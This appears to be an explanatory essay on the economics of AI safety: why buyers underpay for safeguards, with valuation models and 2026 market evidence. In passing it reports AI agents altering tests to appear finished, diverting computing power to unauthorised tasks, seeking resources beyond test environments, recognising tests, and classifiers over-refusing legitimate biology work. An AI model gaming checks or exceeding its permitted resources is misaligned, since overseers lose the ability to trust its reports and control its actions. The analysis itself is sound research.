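# Why buyers underpay for AI safety features that prevent later harm

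## How to value a purchase that prevents harm

Businesses that use artificial intelligence (AI) usually rent it from a provider, which trains a model and sells access by the month or by the amount of text processed. Many of the buyers are deployers, businesses that use the model in their own work or products, such as a travel agency with a chatbot on its website or a bank that uses AI to sort its invoices. Because AI systems make mistakes and people misuse them, sellers also offer safety features. An AI safety feature is anything a buyer gets with an AI system to make harm less likely or smaller, such as extra safety training, safeguards, monitoring, testing or audits.

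A buyer pays for a safety feature now, but the benefit, if there is one, is a harm that doesn't happen, perhaps years later and perhaps to somebody else. Customers' money is one of the main things that could fund work on alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend) and reliability (getting it to do so every time), so it matters whether customers will pay for such features. Economic theory offers several reasons to expect that they will pay too little. This claim is plausible but ambiguous, because "too little" can mean too little for the buyer's own good, too little given what the seller knows, or too little for everybody else's good. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

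### What the buyer gets

A content filter is a second program that screens what users send to a model and what the model sends back. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents out models from many providers and charges separately for such filters. AWS cut the price by 80%, to $0.15 per 1,000 text units (the blocks by which it bills), according to its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). The same package includes a grounding check, which compares a model's answer with documents the deployer has supplied and catches unsupported statements. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* presents this check as a way to filter hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that language models sometimes produce.

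AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own. A deployer can run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot touch live systems. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, rates sandboxing as an effective way to limit the harm an agent can do. It adds that sandboxing also limits the work the agent can do.

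Buyers can see the benefit of a grounding check much sooner than that of a sandbox. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions a day and the check cuts the wrong answers from 50 to 30. The deployer's staff will notice the improvement within a week, and if they see none, they can cancel. A sandbox may run for years before it stops an agent from deleting a customer database, and on every other day the deployer sees only the tasks it kept the agent from finishing. Content filters fall somewhere between, since they often stop small embarrassments but very rarely stop a disaster. AWS sells filters and grounding checks together, so healthy sales of the package would not show that buyers value protection against disasters, because they might be paying for better answers.

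### The most a buyer would pay

Willingness to pay is the highest price at which a buyer would still buy. People who expect to haggle have a reason to understate it, so researchers use a rule that removes that reason. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI assistants, asked participants for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants, then picked one of the four at random. Participants who bid at least the cost of providing that assistant got it at cost. Those who bid less got nothing and paid nothing. Because the bid affects whether the sale happens but not the price, participants do best by bidding exactly what the assistant is worth to them. If it is worth £5 to someone, bidding £3 could mean missing the chance to buy it for £4, and bidding £7 could mean paying £6 for it.

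The same method would value a safety feature as the most a buyer would pay for the assistant with the feature, minus the most the same buyer would pay for it without the feature. The result can be negative because a safeguard sometimes blocks a legitimate request (over-refusal), and the buyer notices this immediately.

We can learn less about what a safeguard is worth to a buyer from its market price than from a bid. A deployer that pays $0.15 for AWS's filter might well have paid the old price, which was $0.75 judging by the size of the cut. Some safeguards also cost very little. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list included GPT OSS Safeguard 120B, a model built for screening, at $0.15 per million tokens read (a token is a fragment of a word). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's frontier models, cost $5.50 per million tokens read and $33 per million written. A deployer that had Sol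 read a million tokens and write a million would pay $38.50. Having the safeguard model read all of them would add 30 cents, plus a little for the verdicts it writes. A deployer that turns this down probably objects to the over-refusals, the delay and the work of setting it up.

### Chance times cost

The usual way to value prevention starts from the expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its cost. For example, if a company's AI agent has a 4% chance each year of causing a serious incident, and an incident would cost everyone affected a total of $10 million, the expected loss is $400,000 a year. A safety feature that cuts the chance to 2% would save $200,000 a year on average.

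In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways to deal with a possible loss besides buying insurance: self-protection, which makes the loss less likely, and self-insurance, which makes it smaller. A company uses self-protection when it requires an employee to approve every payment its AI agent makes, and self-insurance when it caps the amount the agent can spend in a day. Some features do both, such as a monitor that prevents some incidents and interrupts others partway through.

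Self-protection, which lowers the chance of a loss, and self-insurance, which lowers its size, can reduce expected loss equally. Halving a 4% chance of losing $10 million saves $200,000 on average, and so does halving the $10 million. But a cautious buyer would value them differently. Suppose either one costs $150,000 and the company bears the whole loss. If the incident happens, a company that bought self-insurance is out $5.15 million, while one that bought self-protection is out $10.15 million, which is more than if it had bought nothing. Dislike of large losses therefore gives a buyer a clear reason to prefer self-insurance to no purchase, but may not give it a reason to buy self-protection. Ehrlich and Becker suspected that a gambler might have as strong a reason to self-protect as a cautious person. So companies' fear of a catastrophe may not make up for whatever else holds down their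 spending on prevention. The invented example leaves this fear out and treats the buyer as indifferent between a certain cost and a gamble with the same average cost.

The saving also comes later than the payment. Discounting means giving a future cost or benefit less weight than a present one, and economists usually express it as a yearly factor, δ. With δ = 0.95, a dollar a year from now counts as 95 cents today. If the company pays at the start of the year and the incident would come at the end, the feature is worth 0.95 × $200,000, or $190,000, to society.

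The company will put a lower value on the purchase, because only $4 million of the $10 million harm would fall on it, in repairs and lost business. The other $6 million would fall on its customers and on strangers. A cost or benefit that falls on people outside the purchase is called an externality, and a buyer acting in its own interest leaves it out. The company's own saving is 2% of $4 million, or $80,000, which is worth $76,000 after discounting.

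Externalities can be less obvious than a cost that falls directly on someone else. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a theoretical paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to unauthorised tasks. The more capacity agents divert across the whole economy, the more likely a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output. An investor in AI capacity allows for its own exposure to that loss but takes the probability as given, because no single firm changes it noticeably, even though all firms together do.

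Pinter also gives a reason not to multiply $190,000 by the number of companies. The $190,000 is the value of one purchase if the rest of the economy doesn't change. When every firm in the model spends more on verifying what its agents do, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which restores some of the agents' incentive to divert. Human welfare may not rise as a result, but it can rise if firms make a small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification.

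### Present bias

Ordinary discounting is steady: the second year counts for less than the first in the same proportion as the first counts for less than today. People often behave differently, with a jump between now and everything that is not now. This is present bias, an extra weight on costs and benefits that arrive immediately. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, give the standard formula, in which u(0) is the satisfaction or discomfort a person feels now, u(1) what the person feels one period later, and so on:

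value now = u(0) + β[δu(1) + δ²u(2) + δ³u(3) + ...]

This is ordinary discounting if β is 1. A β below 1 reduces the value of everything in the future by the same extra proportion, no matter how far away it is. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used this form in 1968 to model how one generation weighs the welfare of the next, and Laibson applied it to a single consumer's choices over time in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997).

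*Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) shows why a steeper δ cannot explain short-term impatience. If someone discounts at a steady rate and cares just 1% more about today than about tomorrow, that 1% compounds over 365 days. Today would then matter to them about 40 times as much as a day a year from now, which is true of nobody. Noticeable impatience over short spans is therefore evidence of present bias.

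If β is 0.7, again an invented value, the $76,000 falls to $53,200, and the company declines to buy at a price of $60,000. But if asked today whether it would buy a year from now, it says yes. The price and the saving are then both in the future, so β shrinks both, and the price feels like $39,900 and the saving like $50,540. When next year comes, the price is immediate again and the company declines. A buyer who does not foresee this can plan every year to buy the feature the next year and never do it. O'Donoghue and Rabin call such people naive and those who foresee their own change of mind sophisticated, and they think that at least some naivety fits behaviour better.

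There is a serious difficulty in applying any of this to a company. Present bias concerns the timing of pleasures and pains, and the formula does not discount bank transfers. A firm that can borrow and lend freely should compare a payment now with a saving later at the market rate of interest, whatever its managers' temperament; Ericson and Laibson trace the point to Frank Ramsey in 1928. The $53,200 makes sense only if the dollars stand in for something that people feel. It might be the tedium of installing the feature, complaints about over-refusal, or a manager's discomfort at overrunning this year's budget. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn, too, that economists sometimes put down to present bias what has other causes. (What researchers have measured, in people and in firms, comes under "How people and companies treat costs that come late or seldom".)

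### Claims that the buyer cannot check

So far we have assumed that the buyer believes the seller. But safety is often a quality that the seller knows and the buyer cannot check, even after the purchase. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), an experiment on how people choose AI systems they cannot judge in advance, calls good systems "peaches" and bad ones "lemons", as in the used-car trade. Some of its lemons match the peaches on accuracy that outsiders can measure but are worse in another way. Users gain from a peach and lose from a lemon, so a buyer who cannot tell them apart should pay no more than the average of the gain and the loss, weighted by how common each type is.

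If the company believes that half of all such features work as advertised and the other half do nothing, it will treat this one as having half the claimed effect. The most it will pay drops from $53,200 to $26,600, or 14% of what the feature is worth to society. A seller whose feature works gets no more than a seller whose feature does nothing, and if a working feature costs more than $26,600 to supply, only the features that do nothing are worth selling.

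In the experiment's conditions without disclosure, participants can learn about quality over repeated trials. A company that buys protection against a rare incident can hardly learn this way. If the yearly chance of an incident is 4%, the company has about a 66% chance of going ten years without one. If the feature lowers the yearly chance to 2%, that rises to about 82%. Ten years without an incident are likely either way, so they give the company almost no evidence about whether the money was well spent. The company can judge the grounding check from experience, because the check reduces errors by twenty a day.

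The buyer also can't always get the answer by asking. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers keep private much of what they know about safety problems found during development and results from internal tests. They also report that tests before release often predict real-world behaviour poorly, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. For some features, then, the seller doesn't know the true effect either, and most sellers could not honestly make a claim as precise as "from 4% to 2%".

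### Three standards of underpaying

The company in the example would pay $26,600. Whether that is too little depends on the comparison.

One standard is the buyer's own long-run interest. It removes the company's present bias by setting β to 1, but leaves its share of the loss and its doubts unchanged. The company would then pay $38,000, so by this standard it underpays by $11,400. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue for judging people's welfare this way, from a point of view at which no cost or benefit is immediate, though they concede that economists have not agreed on a single criterion. Ericson and Laibson are more reserved, and prefer the term "present-focused" because "bias" assumes that the behaviour is a mistake. Some of it may not be. For example, a person who doubts that a promised benefit will arrive has good reason to favour what is available now.

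Another standard is what a fully informed buyer would pay. If the company were just as impatient but knew the truth about the feature, it would pay $53,200. Buyers can also overpay by this standard. A company that believed a sales pitch that the feature removed the risk altogether would pay $106,400, far more than the $76,000 the feature saves it.

The third standard is the social value, $190,000, and it is the only one that counts harm to people outside the purchase. Even that gullible company would pay less than this. A patient, well-informed and entirely rational buyer can still underpay by this measure, and here it would do so by $114,000.

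The effects of the three causes multiply (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.14), so removing one cause helps less than one might hope while the others remain.

| What changes | Most the buyer would pay | Share of social value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $26,600 | 14% |
| Present bias disappears | $38,000 | 20% |
| The buyer learns the true effect | $53,200 | 28% |
| The whole $10 million falls on the buyer | $66,500 | 35% |
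| Present bias and doubt both disappear | $76,000 | 40% |
| All three causes disappear | $190,000 | 100% |

A law that made the company pay for every dollar of harm would raise its willingness to pay more than any other single change, but only to about a third of the social value. Other numbers would give a different ranking of the changes.

A low willingness to pay does damage only when it stops a worthwhile sale. If the feature costs $20,000 to supply, the company buys it anyway. At $60,000 the company refuses, but it would buy if it were patient and informed. At $100,000 it would refuse even then, although society would gain $90,000 from the sale. At $250,000 the company is right to refuse, because the feature costs more than it is worth to society as a whole.

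### Delay and underinvestment in the International AI Safety Reports

The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which governments commissioned and 96 experts wrote, lists delay among the reasons companies may spend too little on reducing risk. Economic theory suggests that market actors may systematically underinvest when the consequences of their actions come much later, and because the harm is uncertain, it is hard to say how much spending would be enough. The report also compares many of the harms to those of pollution and tobacco, which fall on society. Competition is another cause it gives. A model costs a great deal to develop and very little to supply to one more customer, so the leader can take most of the market, and a developer that skips some testing may become the leader. Early airlines with thin profit margins sometimes cut corners on safety in a similar way.

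Most of this is theory or evidence from other industries. Bengio acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were "currently lacking". A year later, Bengio and colleagues classed the problem as a market failure, because private actors have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Their example is an AI system that lets people make fake intimate images of someone without consent. The victim is harmed but has no part in the sale. They also note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence so far on how well these work over time.

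Both reports are mainly about the companies that make AI, and they address what customers would pay only indirectly, most clearly in a counterargument. Bengio acknowledges that releasing risky models could damage users' trust and a company's reputation, which over the long run might give developers a stronger incentive to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests. That incentive would work well for wrong answers, which users see. For rare incidents, it requires customers to identify the model that caused a harm and switch to another company, and they are least able to do that when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

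Researchers have since begun to build formal models. Pinter asks whether market prices can keep AI agents in check. He asked frontier AI models for plausible magnitudes, and their central estimates imply fairly little diversion for now. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) deals more directly with buyers. It describes one provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots, each of which can pay for additional safety training. In the basic version, the firms bear all the losses from an accident, through damaged reputation or regulatory penalties, so the provider's reason to make the model safer is the money the firms will pay for it.

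## What buyers of AI models paid for in 2026

Buyers can seldom pay for safety training separately. Most rent a model at a single price that includes the provider's safety work. How much they value the safety alone has to be inferred from which providers they choose, what reasons they give and what they complain about.

### The sales of a safety-minded provider

The best evidence that safety helps sell AI models comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, states that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic also tells investors in the filing that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract enterprises.

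*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. More than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over the twelve months to September, and about 250 of them brought in at least $10 million. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). In the third quarter, these companies spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic. Even if a twentieth of that money went to safety work, it would be less than 0.005% of their expenses. So if large companies underpay for AI safety, it isn't because they can't afford to pay more.

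So a provider can advertise its caution and still grow very fast, but it is harder to say that the caution caused the growth. Claude is also good at writing software, which businesses readily pay for. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of its September 2026 models, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%. Fable cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, 1.5 to 2 times what AWS charged for Sol. The coding score explains why customers paid the higher price at least as well as the safety record does. A public benefit corporation may also do more safety work than its customers ask for because its founders believe in it, in which case its sales would be very weak evidence of demand for that work.

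Other statements in the filing suggest that safety was not what attracted buyers. Models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. These models have the shortest record in use, and a buyer who cared mostly about proven safety would wait before adopting them. The figure is weak evidence, though, because new models can be safer than old ones. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 significantly less likely than its predecessor to seek resources outside its test environment when set an impossible task. Anthropic also warns investors that its precautions could slow its gains in capability relative to rivals. That would be a smaller worry if customers paid enough for the precautions to offset the slower gains. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning that the company's dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers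 to delay or forgo purchases.

Companies write S-1 filings for investors, with advice from lawyers, so what a filing emphasizes is a poor guide to what the company believes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company and plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, Anthropic apparently expects investors to see those costs as a drawback.

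The summer of 2026 was fairly close to a test of whether customers leave a provider that has safety trouble. OpenAI paused some work on its models after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes an essay in which Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, treats the incident as an early case of AI systems escaping human containment. Anthropic, where cautious businesses might have gone instead, struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter by Mowshowitz's account. Its revenue rose 45% over three months to $16.8 billion, which was slow for Anthropic. He attributes this to a rough patch in the relative quality of its models, OpenAI's impressive new Astra model and customers' dislike of Anthropic's data storage rules, and he mentions a possible seasonal dip. Too much happened at once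 for the episode to settle the question, but Mowshowitz doesn't mention customers moving to Anthropic for safety, and he would probably have noticed if many had.

### What "security" means to a business buyer

Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at US companies for *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2024). "Security and safety considerations" was the most common reason for moving to a new language model, at 46%, but price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%) were close behind. When Menlo asked what mattered in choosing AI applications rather than models, only 1% named price. Software buyers care about price in both cases, so the answers probably reflect the wording of the questions as much as the buyers' priorities. The survey is also two years old, and none of the models its respondents were choosing between is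 current.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has invested in OpenAI. Its survey *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* covered 100 chief information officers, the executives in charge of a company's computing. It found that security and cost had moved closer to accuracy and reliability in importance when companies chose a model. Its 2026 survey, *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, covered 100 executives at very large companies. It found that 44% had Anthropic's models in live use, and a16z linked Anthropic's rise to better performance in software development and data analysis. With samples of 100, a difference of several percentage points could easily be chance. Menlo and a16z also both gain if companies buy more AI, and the finding more favourable to safety comes from Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic.

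The larger difficulty is the word "security", which in corporate purchasing usually covers who can get into a system, where the supplier stores the customer's data and whether the data can leak. A model may be secure in all these ways and still lie to its users or help someone build a weapon. Menlo's category combines security and safety, so a respondent worried only about leaks would have ticked the same box as one worried only about the model's behavior.

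Demand for security can conflict with safety, as it did among Anthropic's customers in 2026. Anthropic at first required business customers to let it store their data so that it could catch misuse of its most capable models. Many businesses instead want zero data retention, under which the provider keeps none of their data. Their wish for security was therefore a wish for less monitoring, which is a safety feature. A survey that listed them as demanding "security and safety" would have counted that wish as demand for safety.

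Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it developed with more than 100 customers. The data stays on cloud infrastructure that the customer controls, automated checks still look for misuse, and the customer's own staff do any human review by default. If the system works as Anthropic describes, customers' objections led to a better design, with the privacy they wanted and most of the monitoring Anthropic wanted. But eligible customers got their privacy before the old monitoring was replaced. The new system was to arrive in phases from the autumn, and until then they could use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

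### Blocked requests and prevented harms

Customers complained even more loudly about refusals. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's tests indicated the model could give someone trying to make a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere, and that much legitimate research looks like weapons work. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against.

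The safeguard was a classifier, a smaller AI system that filters content. Fable handed flagged requests to Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic knew that a classifier this broad would flag a great many harmless requests. The company argues that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

Users noticed the safeguards straight away. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes harmless requests setting off the safeguards, sessions stopping in the middle of a task and a running joke that the model would not explain where babies come from. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a routing company, which sends each customer request to whichever model suits it. He said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because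 of the interventions. His business depends on customers using several models, so he is not a neutral source, but Anthropic acted as if he was right. On August 7 it announced a new classifier that cut biology-related handovers by about 85%. With Fable 5.1 in September it also loosened the cybersecurity safeguards, and users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. It presented both changes as part of its response to customer feedback.

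Customers could get results this quickly partly because they were free to leave. Usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, and Franzen notes that much of the revenue came without long-term commitments. A developer whose session stops can switch to a competitor within minutes.

Customers can't react to a harm that was prevented. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 biology questions in a day, ten of them from people who mean harm. A classifier that blocks every question stops those ten but annoys the 99,990 other users. A better classifier blocks only 15,000 questions, an 85% cut. If those include all ten, it protects the public just as well and spares 85,000 people a nuisance. If it blocks 15,000 but misses two of the ten, users are just as pleased, and no customer can tell the difference.

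The example also shows why fewer interventions need not mean less safety. A classifier is better if it can tell a medical student from a poisoner. Users who meet fewer needless blocks also have less reason to switch to a provider with weaker safeguards or look for ways around the current ones. Anthropic says it rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, retrained it and checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. On this evidence, the biology change seems to have been mostly a real improvement.

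But the announcement gives a figure for false alarms and none for the dangerous requests that the old and new classifiers missed. Customers can check the false-alarm figure against their own experience, and they rewarded progress on it. Progress on missed dangerous requests depends on the provider's conscience, or its fear of a disaster or a regulator. The cybersecurity change is also less clear-cut than the biology one, because part of the reduction in false alarms came from changing what the model may do. Fable 5.1 may now search software for vulnerabilities, though not write the code to exploit them, so some of the old safeguards' deliberate blocks count as false alarms under the new rules. Letting defenders find weaknesses may well be the right policy, but it is different from making the classifier more accurate.

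Buyers also have little reason to pay for safeguards against misuse that harms other people. If someone uses Claude to make a weapon, the victims will almost certainly not include the accounting firm that rents Claude to write reports. Even a perfectly patient and well-informed accounting firm would value the biology classifier at roughly zero, or below zero if it ever interrupts the work. The firm underpays only relative to the classifier's value to society. It would have more reason to pay for a safeguard that stops an agent from deleting the firm's files, since it would bear that loss.

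Anthropic sells the same model under two names, which gives a rough measure of how much safeguards reduce performance for legitimate users. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone. Mythos 5.1 is identical except for looser safeguards, and is available only to organisations Anthropic has vetted. Mythos scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, about five percentage points above Fable, whose safeguards passed some of the tasks to a weaker model. Because buyers cannot freely choose between the two, there is no market price for avoiding the safeguards, and buyers may value the five points a lot or a little.

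Customers will apparently put up with some over-refusal from a model that is good enough. On the day Anthropic loosened its safeguards, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it. Mowshowitz nonetheless gives Astra as one of the reasons for OpenAI's strong quarter. A provider with a clear lead in capability can adopt stricter safeguards with less risk of losing customers than one that is trying to catch up.

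Some customers want fewer safeguards because they are breaking the seller's rules. Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were violating its policies or terms of service, Fried reports. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of about $33 billion. Some outside experts think much of it came from distillation, in which a competitor asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Better enforcement would cost Anthropic some of that revenue in the short run, while the public would share the benefit, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards.

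### Four cents on the dollar

A natural way to look for underpayment is to compare what the world spends on AI with what it spends on making AI safe. The research firm Gartner estimates something close to this. It puts 2026 spending at about $2.8 billion on securing AI and $64 billion on AI models and platforms, or a little over four cents on security for every dollar spent on models and platforms.

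The ratio does not measure underpayment, mainly because most safety work is not sold separately. When a company rents Claude, part of the price pays for testing, safety training and classifiers, but all of it counts as spending on models. If providers spent 5% of that $64 billion on such work, that would be $3.2 billion, more than the entire separate market. The 5% is invented, because providers do not publish a comparable figure. The ratio also leaves out a deployer's own precautions, such as the hours its employees spend approving an agent's payments.

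The $2.8 billion is also an uncertain guide to safety, because securing AI includes protecting it from thieves and intruders, and much of that is data protection that buyers wanted anyway. Spending can also fall without any loss of protection. After AWS's price cut, a deployer that had been paying $75,000 a year for content filters would have paid $15,000 for the same screening. A falling ratio could therefore mean that buyers had stopped caring or that safeguards had become cheaper.

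Even a perfect count of all safety spending would not show how much spending would be worthwhile. That depends on how much harm additional safety work prevents. Four cents would be far too little if another cent prevented ten cents' worth of harm, but it would be too much if the last cent prevented none.

### Consumers' opinions and consumers' money

In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology-policy think tank, 80% of US adults favoured keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. But the respondents were not paying for anything. A person can also support a rule that binds every company and decline to pay extra for a safer chatbot without contradicting themselves, because one person's purchase does almost nothing to reduce a risk that everybody shares.

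Most experiments in which people spend real money are about privacy, and the best known are older than today's chatbots. Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2012), in *Unwillingness to Pay for Privacy*, let people buy a DVD from one of two online shops that were identical except that one asked for more sensitive personal data. Almost all buyers chose that shop when it was one euro cheaper, and they bought from both shops equally often when the prices were the same. The second result is more surprising because privacy cost nothing extra. Many buyers may not have noticed the difference or may have thought the data harmless, in which case their choices are weak evidence of how they would value a privacy risk they took seriously.

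In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) found that shoppers' willingness to pay for privacy depended on whether they already had it. They gave each shopper either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that linked purchases to the shopper's name, then offered to swap it for the other. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, giving up $2 for privacy. Of those who started with the $12 card, only about one in ten gave up $2 to become anonymous. The price of privacy was the same for both groups, so no single figure describes what shoppers would pay for it. If AI safety works the same way, people would be more willing to pay to keep a safeguard that came with their chatbot than to buy it as an extra. That would be an argument for building safety into the product and charging one price, as providers mostly do.

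Buyers also behaved differently when they could see how sellers compared on privacy. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2011) had people shop through a search engine that showed a privacy rating beside each seller. Some paid roughly 60 cents extra on an item costing about $15 to buy from sellers with better ratings. So part of the gap between what people say about privacy and what they pay for it comes from the difficulty of judging privacy while shopping.

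These results apply only partly to AI. A leak of personal data hurts the person who chose the shop, whereas many of the harms people fear from AI would fall on everyone, which should make consumers less willing to pay for safety. But a wrong answer about a medicine could hurt the user far more than a shop knowing their date of birth. Many people also use chatbots for free, so they can show a preference for safety only by switching to another chatbot. Researchers could use the bidding method of *PRISM-X* to measure what these users would pay, if they told bidders honestly how the safeguards differ.

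### Whether models that cheat less sell better

In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing ratings of AI agents similar to those privacy ratings. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) shows how often agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might alter the tests instead of fixing the program. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

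The models with low cheating rates are also among the most capable on sale, so their sales don't show that buyers favour honesty. OpenAI and Anthropic have the two lowest rates and sell a great deal to businesses, while Google's cheaper Flash line has the worst rate. A buyer who wanted only capability would have picked much the same models. Of the two models with the lowest rates, Fable, from the company with the reputation for safety, cheated about five times as often as Astra. Google's two models differ so widely that a provider's name alone is a poor guide to how its agents behave.

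Cheating is a useful test of demand because some of the harm falls on the buyer fairly soon. Suppose a deployer gives an agent 1,000 tasks a month that offer a chance to cheat, and each case of cheating costs $50 of an engineer's time to find and repair. The deployer would lose $400 a month at Astra's rate and $2,050 at Fable's, so it should pay up to $1,650 a month more for the lower rate, other things being equal. But it will do so only if it finds the cheating. Until somebody checks, an agent that has altered the tests looks like one that has finished the job, perhaps faster than an agent that did the work. Buyers can therefore go months overrating a model that cheats, while underrating an over-cautious one from the first day.

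The tracker appeared too late to have influenced any of the sales in Anthropic's filing. Any effect should show in 2027. Evidence of one would be customers switching between models of similar price and ability after a cheating rate becomes public, especially if they leave the model that scores higher on everything else.

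## Who pays for safety when one AI provider serves many firms

If deployers come to prefer models that cheat less, somebody still has to pay for the training that reduces cheating. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy of Sofia University, works out who would pay when one provider serves several competing deployers, such as travel agencies. In its economic model, only the deployers bear the cost of an accident, such as a chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, because the provider does not fully control how each deployer adapts and uses the AI. The provider benefits from safety only through the fees it can charge.

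The companies move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each deployer bargains with the provider over its fee.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

The provider therefore spends its money before anyone has agreed to pay for it.

### How much safety a deployer adds

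A deployer's cost for each unit it sells, such as a booking, is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

- a is what a unit would cost with a perfectly trained model.
- b is the extra cost per unit, before any additional training, of accidents that training could prevent.
- k is the number of safety examples the deployer collects to train the model.
- n is the provider's number of examples, with n = 1 standing for the model before additional training.
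- ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general examples carry over to the deployer's work. If ρ is 0.5, 4,096 of the provider's examples do as much good as 64 of the deployer's own.
- β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as examples accumulate. It is a learning rate and has nothing to do with the β of present bias.

(Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb used the same formula for security breaches in 2002.)

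The deployer adds examples until one more would cost as much as it saves. This gives the rule

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), with k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here k* is the number of examples the deployer chooses to add, and k_m is the total it wants, including the provider's contribution. λ is the deployer's cost per example, and A is the profit it loses for each dollar added to its unit cost. Let β = 1, b = $0.02, A = 1,000,000 and λ = $2. Then k_m is the square root of 10,000, or 100. The deployer adds 36 examples if the provider supplies the equivalent of 64, and none if the provider supplies the equivalent of 120.

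Until the provider's contribution passes 100, the deployer cuts its own training by as much as the provider adds, so the provider's extra training saves the deployer money without making the chatbot safer. A higher cost of accidents does make the chatbot safer, but with diminishing returns. Doubling b raises k_m to about 141, which reduces accidents by 29%.

Tsoy assumes that deployers know these quantities and act on them rationally. The company in the first section's example gave a prevented loss only 35% of its true weight because it was both impatient and doubtful. A deployer that discounted accidents this much would stop at 59 examples instead of 100 and have about 70% more accidents.

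The formula suits errors that become steadily rarer with training, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, which could behave very differently. In Pinter's model, where AI agents can cause a loss that hits every firm, the same economy can have two equilibria, one in which the agents divert little computing power and one in which they divert a lot. Unlike the travel agencies' market, this economy has a feedback loop. The prospect of a common loss makes useful work less rewarding to the agents, so they divert more computing power, which makes the loss more likely.

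### Competition between deployers

Tsoy finds that competing deployers generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from its rivals. Winning those customers benefits the deployer but not the industry as a whole. When every deployer makes the same investment, none gets ahead, but all have paid for the extra safety.

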